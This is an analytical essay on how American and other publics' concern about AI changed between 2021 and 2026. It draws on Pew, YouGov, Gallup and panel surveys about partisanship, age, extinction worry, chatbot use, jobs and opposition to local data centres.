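Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about whether ordinary people grow more worried about AI before anything dramatic happens. Pollsters in the United States have asked about AI for more than five years. Concern has grown over that time without a disaster, but nearly all of the growth came in 2023.

### One burst in 2023

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) extends the longest comparable series to June 2026. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) break down the answers by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited, with independents counted under the party they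 lean towards.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

The 2022 figure comes from a December survey and the 2023 figure from one run from 31 July to 6 August, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The 14-point jump therefore happened within about eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most people can't have tried it by the December survey.

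Over the same months, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33%, but what people heard, or how they interpreted it, seems to have affected concern more than how many people heard it. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were concerned, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If seven in every hundred adults had moved from hearing a little to hearing a lot, and had adopted the views of the better-informed group, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point (0.07 × 8). Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little.

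Since then the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, while the technology has improved a great deal. People's feelings may still have changed, because respondents only say which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly uneasy about AI in 2023 and is very worried now would give the same answer both times.

Answers to questions about harm have changed more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). People were also using AI more than before (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*). YouGov (2025) found a similar change slightly earlier: the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was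 46% in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). So Americans probably became more negative about AI in 2025, in a way that a question about concern and excitement was too blunt to detect.

### Young and old, left and right

Age groups also moved in opposite directions while the total stayed stable. Between 2023 and 2026, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%, the first majority in that age group. Now 11% of them are more excited than concerned, down from 25% in 2021. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47%. Worried Americans were typically near or past retirement age in 2023, but are now spread fairly evenly across age groups.

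Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023 and are now 7 points less concerned. Over those three years, concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans, so the total barely moved. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party.

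In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Its whole regression model explained only 8% of the variation. This finding fit the country at the time, when the two parties' levels of concern were crossing, at 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats, but it was out of date by the following summer.

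This looks like an early version of the rival camps that Grace warned about. It may also affect who speaks up. In Granovetter's model, a liberal with mostly liberal friends can now voice worry about AI more easily, because most of that group shares it. The same mechanism has probably made worry harder for conservatives to voice since 2023.

Concern within a party can change because people switch parties or because they change their minds about AI, and the two can't be told apart from party totals alone. If a worried Republican becomes a Democrat for unrelated reasons, Republican concern falls and Democratic concern rises. Switching seems unlikely to explain swings as large as these, though, since few people change parties in three years.

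### Worry about the end of humanity

Worrying about the increased use of AI in daily life is very different from worrying about human extinction. The best evidence on concern about extinction is a question about the end of the human race that YouGov introduced in spring 2023. YouGov asked it twice that April and again in November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reported the 2024 result.

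| Date | Americans surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The series dips in 2024 and then recovers, with no upward trend over the three years. Samples of about 1,100 have a margin of error of roughly four points, so the dip and recovery are probably real, but the difference between 46% and 45% is too small to be meaningful. The share who were "very" concerned was 18% or 19% in April 2023 and 18% in April 2026. The peak, decline and recovery slightly resemble Downs's attention cycle, but seven readings would also fit many other theories.

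Concern about AI ending humanity now also differs by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest wave, from around September 2026. That wave was so close to the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September that some of the increase among liberals may be a reaction to the news. In April 2026, the gap between the parties on this question was still small, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned.

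Even in September, the size of the partisan divide depended on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll for the news outlet Politico from the same month, in which 17% of people on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. People may call a risk "serious" partly to express support for regulation, which Democrats favour more than Republicans do.

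In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. Young people's worry about extinction apparently fell even as their worry about AI in daily life rose.

Young people's attention may have moved from extinction to work and school. But the 2023 figure may also have been too high. In that survey, the age gap was about as wide for asteroids, acts of God and alien invasion as it was for AI, and there is no obvious reason for young people to worry more about aliens. Bogus respondents, who are more common among the young in opt-in samples, would produce such a gap. They can't fully explain it, because there was no age gap on nuclear weapons or world war. They also don't explain the rise among older people, which may be the more trustworthy half of the change.

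YouGov checked whether the design of its first questionnaire had inflated the result. That questionnaire had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence, and a letter warning of "profound risks", before asking about extinction. In the second, YouGov moved the question about pausing AI to the end, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed eight other possible causes. The result was again 46%, so neither the earlier questions nor the lack of an "impossible" option had inflated it much.

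AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of the end of humanity, with 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned about it. Two thirds were that concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war, followed by pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). Alien invasion came last, at 25%. If a quarter of the public will express concern about aliens, a fair part of the 46% probably reflects a general willingness to say yes to frightening possibilities.

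More people were also concerned about extinction by AI than about extinction in general, which concerned only 43% when YouGov asked about it early in the survey. This is illogical, because extinction by AI is a form of extinction. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, again lower than most of the figures for AI alone. Naming a cause makes a danger easier to picture, which raises the number of people who report concern.

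Far more Americans are very concerned about AI's more ordinary harms than about extinction. In April 2026, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio), 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 54% about privacy, compared with 18% about extinction.

### The same people, four months apart

The panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center shows how much the same people changed between February–March and June–July 2026.

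The average changes among those people were close to the changes in the survey totals. The share expecting AI to harm the country changed by −1.4 points, with a range from −5.1 to +2.3, and the rise in the share wanting more regulation was again too small to distinguish from noise. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points, with a range starting at 9.0. The method can therefore detect a change of opinion within four months, but it detected no change in general views of AI.

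Surveying the same people twice measures change more precisely than surveying two separate samples. With separate samples, the variance of the difference is the sum of both variances, or 2σ² if they are equal. When the same people answer twice and their answers correlate at ρ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), because each person's fixed leanings cancel out. The two answers about data centres correlated at 0.55, which should cut the margin of error to about two thirds (√0.45) of what separate samples would give. The margin that the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports fell from about 4.9 points to 3.6, close to the expected reduction.

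Much of the movement in individual answers is probably noise. When asked how much they had heard about AI, people gave answers that correlated at only 0.56 between spring and summer. The share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%, even though the amount a person has ever heard cannot fall. Some people may have taken the question to mean "lately", but others must have answered differently just because they were in a different mood. If answers about a person's own past are this unsteady, answers about the next ten years are unlikely to be any steadier. A third round of interviews would help separate real changes from noise, because only real changes add up over time.

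The panel shows that Americans' general mood about AI stayed level until at least July 2026. The September surge was therefore not the end of a steady rise in alarm through the first half of the year.

### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is much thinner. The Politico poll of September 2026 covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian news item, gives figures for five of them: 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These are almost certainly the shares who wanted to pause AI development, although the item describes them as the shares who see a danger in uncontrolled AI. The American figure matches the 48% who, according to The Blaze, wanted a pause.

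On that reading, Americans are typical of rich Western countries, and the five are within six points of one another. Spain seems to be the exception, since 39.8% there wanted development to continue, compared with 31% of Americans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was also increasing in Britain by that month.

None of these polls covers Asia, Africa or Latin America, and the six-country poll took place during a burst of bad news about AI. That poll can't show whether the 2023 jump in the United States also happened elsewhere, or whether other countries have developed the same political divide.

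### Where AI ranks

The strictest measure of AI's salience is Gallup's open question about the most important problem. Most answers about AI presumably fall under "advancement of computers/technology" in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September 2026, 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category. The figure rounded to zero in several earlier months of the year and was never above 1% from November 2025 onward (Gallup, 2026). In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 31% named some economic problem.

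Gallup may count a few worries about AI under other problems, such as recording "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But that category was also at 1%, so even a generous count gives AI about 2%. *AI 2027* put the figure at 20% by October 2027, which would require at least tenfold growth in 13 months. Mentions of other issues have grown like this, but usually from a higher starting point. Mentions of economic problems rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

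AI does only slightly better when people choose their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American political magazine, in late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Surprisingly, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. According to Jain, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, the rate was about 4 in 73, or one in 18. With this much rounding, the two rates could easily be equal.

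AI looks far more important in surveys that let people choose as many issues as they like. In the autumn of 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote in the midterm elections. AI was very important to 44% of them, and the economy to 84%. This put AI eleventh, just behind gun policy (45%) and ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). Among those backing Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

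| What people had to do | Share for AI |
|---|---|
| Name it unprompted as a most important problem (September 2026) | 1% |
| Put it among their top two issues (May–June 2026) | 6% |
| Call it very important to their vote (autumn 2026) | 44% |
| Say they were very concerned about its role in the economy (September–October 2026) | 50% |

The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults. AI ranks slightly above unemployment (48%) and well below the price of petrol and energy (74%), food (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%). Someone could quote recent figures from this table to argue either that the public cares deeply about AI or that it doesn't care at all.

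Other countries' priorities appear similar. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy, work, governance and safety were named most often. Americans differed mainly in naming politics most often, as people did in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

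### Why worried people rank AI low

The wording of Gallup's question probably accounts for some of the gap, as it did for global warming in the 2009 experiment. But there is a similar gap for climate change. In 2023, 52% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that climate change would end the human race, a higher share than for AI. In September 2026, 1% named the environment, pollution or climate in answer to Gallup's question. Climate change still isn't a top priority for the public, despite decades of warnings, a large movement and many visible disasters. If AI follows the same path, many people could worry about it for a very long time without it ever becoming a priority.

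More urgent problems also explain part of AI's low ranking. The national debt is a helpful comparison because it is also large, real and hard to feel. In an October 2026 poll reported in Rowland (2026), *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, 46% of registered voters put inflation among their top three issues, while 13% chose the debt and government spending, although the government had just spent more on interest on the debt than on national defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied American opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels prices, but people don't think about something as abstract as debt in their daily lives.

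Concern about energy prices shows how fast people respond to a problem they can feel. In January 2026, before the war with Iran, 43% of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy prices. This rose to 60% by July and 74% by October. Issues can also drop down the ranking when another becomes more pressing. Mentions of economic problems in Gallup's question fell from 39% to 20% between September and October 2001, after the terrorist attacks, although the economy had not recovered.

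But competition from other issues can't be the whole explanation. In the midterm list, voters could call AI very important without ranking any other issue lower, and more than half still didn't. Worry about AI also didn't fall when petrol became more expensive. The share very concerned about AI's role in the economy was 49% in July, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and 50% in October, while concern about energy prices rose by 14 points. This is a small piece of evidence against a strict finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that a rise in one worry pushes others down.

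How distant the effects seem probably matters more. In April 2026, 61% of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Extinction seems even more distant, and people have little reason to vote on a catastrophe they expect centuries from now. In 2023, 51% thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years.

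Jain takes this view, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended it. The analogy fits job losses, which people can experience and then vote on, but it fits extinction poorly because no one would survive to vote.

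People may also put AI out of mind because they feel they can't do anything about it. None of these polls measures that feeling directly, and the limited indirect evidence points against it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. People who felt nothing could be done would have little reason to want regulation. But people can want a law and still doubt that their own vote will bring it about, especially when neither party has made a clear offer. Pollsters could settle this easily by asking people whether they think voting or anything else they do would change what happens with AI.

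### What caused the changes

A repeated survey can show that a change happened between two waves, but that interval is often too long to identify the cause. Between December 2022 and August 2023, tens of millions of people tried a chatbot, more than a thousand technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause, and AI became a regular subject on the evening news. Any or all of these might have produced the 14-point jump.

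When YouGov asked about extinction in early April 2023, shortly after the letter appeared, 46% of respondents were already concerned, so whatever caused that level of concern was in place by then. But YouGov had not asked the question before the letter. The letter may have frightened people, or it may have had no effect because they had already been worried for years, perhaps because of films such as *The Terminator*.

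The cause of the partisan swing is also unclear, because annual surveys can't show whether voters or politicians moved first. Voters may have taken cues from elites, in this case a Republican president who wants America to win the AI race and Democrats who attack the technology companies. Or politicians may have noticed where their voters were heading and followed them. Liberals may also have had other reasons, such as data centres' use of energy.

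Short-lived reactions are the hardest for repeated surveys to detect. Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, yet the share of Americans very concerned about AI in the economy was almost the same in early October as in July. Perhaps news about extinction doesn't affect how people think about the economy. Their concern may also have risen for two weeks in September and fallen again before the next survey.

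## Everyday contact with AI: use, work, bills and data centres

Americans' general mood about AI barely moved between 2023 and 2026, but their contact with the technology changed a great deal. Half of them now use chatbots, many use AI at work, and some have learned that a company wants to build a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI and other online services, a few miles from their home. This contact seems to calm some people and worry others, depending on whether they benefit from AI or mainly bear its burdens.

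### Do people who use chatbots worry less?

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though a change in the survey's wording may explain part of the rise. People most often use chatbots to look things up, and 38% of people with jobs use them for work. Three in ten adults, or about six in ten users, say chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of adults say chatbots hurt it.

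People can like using AI and still worry about where it is heading. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans felt anxious about the rise of AI in June 2026 and 48% felt excited about what it could bring to their lives. Those shares add up to 109%, so at least 9% felt both.

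Regular AI users were much less pessimistic than other respondents in a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults, published in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Think AI will make society worse | Trust AI's information at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 31% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 47% | 73% |
| Occasional | 26% | 63% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 65% | 20% |

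People who are calm about AI may be more willing to use it, so we can't conclude that use calms people. Someone who thinks AI will ruin society has a good reason to avoid it. Men also use AI more than women and are less pessimistic about it, so part of the gap between users and non-users is a gap between men and women. There is a hint in the table that use doesn't explain the whole gap, since occasional users trust AI's answers far more than people who never use it but are just as pessimistic about its effect on society.

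A better test follows the same people over time, starting before they could use a chatbot. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues did this in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025). They asked 5,899 people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, first in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, and again in 2024.

| | Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | Had not |
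|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks, 2022 | 61.5% | 35.1% |
| Benefits outweigh risks, 2024 | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| Risks outweigh benefits, 2022 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Risks outweigh benefits, 2024 | 7.2% | 6.6% |

People who later used ChatGPT were already 26 points more favourable towards AI than non-users before it existed. The gap was still 26 points two years later, as both groups had become less favourable by the same amount. A pollster with only the 2024 figures could easily have attributed the whole gap to ChatGPT.

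Use may still have had an effect, because more of the users started with a good opinion of AI, which could then worsen. Isaksen and colleagues compared people who had given the same answer in 2022 and found a difference among the undecided. Of those who went on to use ChatGPT, 29% came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. But some of the undecided may have tried ChatGPT because they were already warming to AI. The sample was also unusual. The participants were 65 on average, about half had diabetes, and very few of the ChatGPT users used it often.

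People who choose to use AI may already view it differently from those who don't, so some experiments assign its use at random. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest to work without it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Their fear of losing their own job did not change.

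*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found a narrower effect in an experiment with 220 people in April 2023. A short conversation with a chatbot reduced fear of that chatbot and of familiar uses such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. The two results may not conflict, because an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of 7 to 10 points. With 110 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about 13 points.

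Using AI probably makes people a little calmer about it, at least immediately afterwards. Neither experiment shows whether the effect lasts, and even a lasting effect would barely change national polls. If taking up a chatbot permanently made a person ten points less likely to see AI as a threat, the 16-point rise in use between 2024 and 2026 would lower the national figure by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10). Almost any bad news could cancel that out. In the survey firm Conjointly's own polls, reported in *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it*, the share using ChatGPT frequently rose from 11% to 23% between June 2023 and December 2025, while the wish to halt AI did not weaken. Concern has risen fastest among Americans under 30, who are also especially likely to use AI.

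Better evidence may come from Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, who surveyed a group of Americans about their use of AI and attitudes to it every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The six rounds let the researchers check whether people's attitudes improve before or after they start using AI.

### Jobs: other people's and one's own

In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to McClain and Park. The increase was larger among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University, which asks about job opportunities without specifying a time frame, found a steeper rise.

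| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| AI affects day-to-day life "a lot" | 21% | 21% |
| Has used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |

Expectations of job losses rose by 14 points in a year when people noticed no greater effect of AI on their own lives. Most of the people who began to expect job losses therefore probably picked up the idea from the news, executives' announcements or someone they know, rather than from their own experience.

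It is consistent for 70% to expect fewer jobs while only 30% of workers fear for their own. If AI eliminated one job in five, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the four in five workers who thought theirs was safe. The British experiment offers another explanation. People who had just used ChatGPT for office tasks saw no extra danger to themselves but became more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to gain from AI personally and wanted help for those who would lose. On this view, people worry about jobs mostly on behalf of others, which may be one reason this worry has had so little influence on how they rank AI as an issue.

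Pollsters know much more about the job losses people expect than about those that have happened, which are hard to count. If Dana, the hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio, loses her job next spring, her employer may blame slow sales, and she may never find out whether new software was the reason. A graduate who can't find a job won't appear in any count of layoffs because she hasn't lost one.

The share of Americans using AI at work every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November, according to NORC. For most of these people, AI at work has so far meant a new tool. That could change quickly if employers start replacing staff in large numbers, and fear of losing work to AI would then be based on personal experience for the first time.

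### The data centre down the road

Opinion about data centres has moved faster than opinion about anything else to do with AI. The news site Heatmap asked Americans four times in a year, in the same words each time, whether they would support a data centre near their home. In August 2025, 43% were in favour and 42% against. Opposition then rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and about three quarters in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup result almost identical to Heatmap's for May, with seven in ten Americans opposed, including the 48% of Americans who were strongly opposed.

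Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) shows which harms people associate with data centres. The table gives the share of adults who called them "mostly bad" in each area.

| Mostly bad for… | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
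| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Energy bills are part of the explanation. Worry about petrol and energy prices rose steeply over the same months because of the war with Iran, and people facing higher bills may have been looking for someone to blame. But the largest increase was for quality of life nearby, which has little to do with the price of oil.

Living next to a data centre also can't explain most of the opposition. Between January and August, the share who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose by 18 points in rural areas, where companies plan to build most of the new ones, but it also rose by 10 points in cities. People seem to be reacting largely to what they hear. In January, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views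 of data centers' impact are more negative*. As with chatbots, the influence could also run the other way, since someone already angry about a data centre will read more about it.

A New York Times and Siena poll asked 1,503 likely voters in September 2026 about their main concern about AI data centres. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% named water use or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, 18% general distrust or dislike of AI, 10% regulation and 9% the local economy and jobs. If these answers are taken at face value, fewer than one in five respondents objected mainly to AI itself.

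The true share may be higher, because dislike of AI could also make people more likely to believe it harms the environment. In an Associated Press and NORC poll that month, 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, while only about three in ten were as concerned about meat production or air travel (Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Raising animals for meat produces far more greenhouse gas than data centres do, so people who worry more about AI than about meat are probably not thinking only of the environment.

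A dispute in Tucson, Arizona, shows how local opposition can develop. In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres of desert for a data centre called Project Blue. Residents objected to the water and electricity it would use, and to the secrecy, since officials had signed confidentiality agreements and would not say which company it was for. Hundreds of people packed public meetings that summer. To get city water, the developer needed Tucson to annex the land, and on 6 August the city council unanimously refused. The developer then pursued the project on the same site, which remained outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needed much less water.

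Many such disputes have delayed or stopped the project. The research group Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked in the second quarter of 2026, according to the French news item *54 % des américains considèrent désormais les centres de données IA comme* (2026). Politicians have noticed this opposition, and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who had supported expansion, announced a statewide moratorium on new data centres in August.

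In a Pew Research Center survey before the midterm elections, 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who back building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. Even among people voting Republican, whose president supports construction, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. Fewer people object to all new data centres than to one nearby. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 56% wanted limits on data centres and 38% wanted to ban new ones altogether, and most voters cared more about the economy and foreign policy.

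### Do small grievances add up?

Some people expect concern about AI to build from many small grievances, such as a higher bill, a lost contract or a noisy building, without any dramatic event. Data centres are the best evidence for this. Opposition to having one nearby grew by about 33 points in a year, without a disaster to cause it. That is more than twice the rise in general concern about AI in 2023. The opposition also led to action, which worry about AI has rarely done.

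The theories of how alarm spreads help to explain why. A public meeting shows residents how many of their neighbours object, which removes the pluralistic ignorance that keeps people from voicing their worries. Each person who speaks also makes it less embarrassing for the next, as in Grace's account of escalation. And a data centre has an address, a named developer and a date for the council vote, so its opponents have a meeting to attend, which people worried about AI in general do not.

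But the grievances have not led to greater concern about AI as a whole. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change. If anger about data centres quickly increased general concern, the panel should have shown at least some of that increase. The effect could still be slow or limited to one side of politics. Democrats account for much of the growing worry about AI's environmental impact, and their general concern about AI has been rising too.

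### Does familiarity make each advance unremarkable?

The opposite prediction is that people get used to AI, so each new ability impresses them less than the last. This effect resembles the Lemoine effect, but ordinary use causes it rather than false alarms.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, found some support for this in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same people repeatedly during 2023, expecting to catch the start of a panic about ChatGPT. More than half of the respondents had heard of ChatGPT by the first months of the year. Over the year, those who knew of it came to expect its effect on society to be slightly smaller and slightly better. The amount and tone of the news coverage they had been exposed to made no measurable difference to these views.

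The American figures fit this too. The share of people who had used AI to research a topic grew by 14 points in the year to March 2026, but the share who felt that AI affected their daily lives a lot did not grow. People may stop thinking of a tool as AI once they use it every day.

However, people can get used to a product and still worry about the technology. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought too slowly. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more worried about particular risks. The Dutch study covers only the first year of ChatGPT, when the public was learning about one product. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to describe a series of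 real advances to the same people over several years and see whether their reactions weakened.

### From jobs and bills to loss of control

People who have one worry about AI tend to have others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including a threat to their own job, and combined the answers into a single scale with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87. For a scale of k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so the average correlation here is about 0.46. Differences in how much people worry about one outcome therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in how much they worry about another (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

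A correlation like this doesn't show that one worry causes another, because anxious people may worry about everything. It would be stronger evidence if the worries rose together, but the data on this are mixed. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points, and concern about AI ending humanity also rose, but only back to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, that concern apparently fell between 2023 and 2026 while their expectations of job losses rose.

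In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity but did not change their fear for their own jobs. This is the clearest sign that the two worries can change separately, and it suggests that worry about extinction is not just an extension of worry about work.

Many people who fear that AI will take jobs don't strongly fear extinction. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports an October 2026 poll of more than 2,500 Americans. Over six in ten saw a high risk that AI would eliminate a large number of jobs, while about a third were strongly worried that it could lead to human extinction. Even if everyone strongly worried about extinction also feared for jobs, about half of those who feared for jobs didn't share that worry.

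Loss of control can also mean something short of extinction. In the same poll, worries that AI would break into secure computer systems, or that people would gradually lose the ability to make their own decisions, were about as common as worries about jobs. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who thought the people developing AI did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% in the year to March 2026, while 5% thought they did. People who object to distant companies making decisions could connect a dispute over a data centre to a wider worry about who controls AI. Tucson residents' complaints about secrecy were partly an objection of this kind. This worry is about people and companies controlling AI, and worrying that nobody will be able to control it is a further step.

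Everyday grievances seem to have stayed mostly separate from fear of losing control of AI, although people with different worries can still support the same policy. For example, someone who wants lower bills and someone who fears superintelligence can both vote against a data centre. If the developer offered to pay for its own power supply, that could satisfy the first voter but would not address the second voter's fear.

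## Observed events: from the launch of ChatGPT to the September 2026 resignation

Bills, data centres and fears about jobs have made Americans angrier about parts of AI without making most of them more afraid of losing control of it. A single event might raise that fear faster. To find out, researchers usually measure attention or concern before and after an event and attribute the difference to the event.

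This method is weak because other things change at the same time. Suppose 40% of people think badly of AI in one month and 45% the next, and a famous researcher resigns in between. Electricity bills may also have risen, an election campaign may have started, and the two samples will differ by chance. The five-point rise combines all these effects, and two readings aren't enough to separate them. A shorter interval helps because it leaves less time for other changes. Earlier readings also help because they show whether the figure was already rising.

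Attention sometimes changes without an event that explains it. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and returned to their earlier trend on 2 August. The European Commission's consultation on high-risk AI systems does not match this timing, because it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and ran for only six weeks. The abrupt start and stop look more like automated searches, or a change in how Google counts searches, than like people becoming worried and calming down.

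Researchers also tend to study events they already know were big. Anyone who looks only at those will find that warnings produce alarm, so the warnings people ignored matter just as much.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product that people could try for themselves, on 30 November 2022. The launch was sudden and the public learned of it at the same time as officials did, but it hurt nobody, so it doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points over the following months, though ChatGPT may not account for all of that increase.

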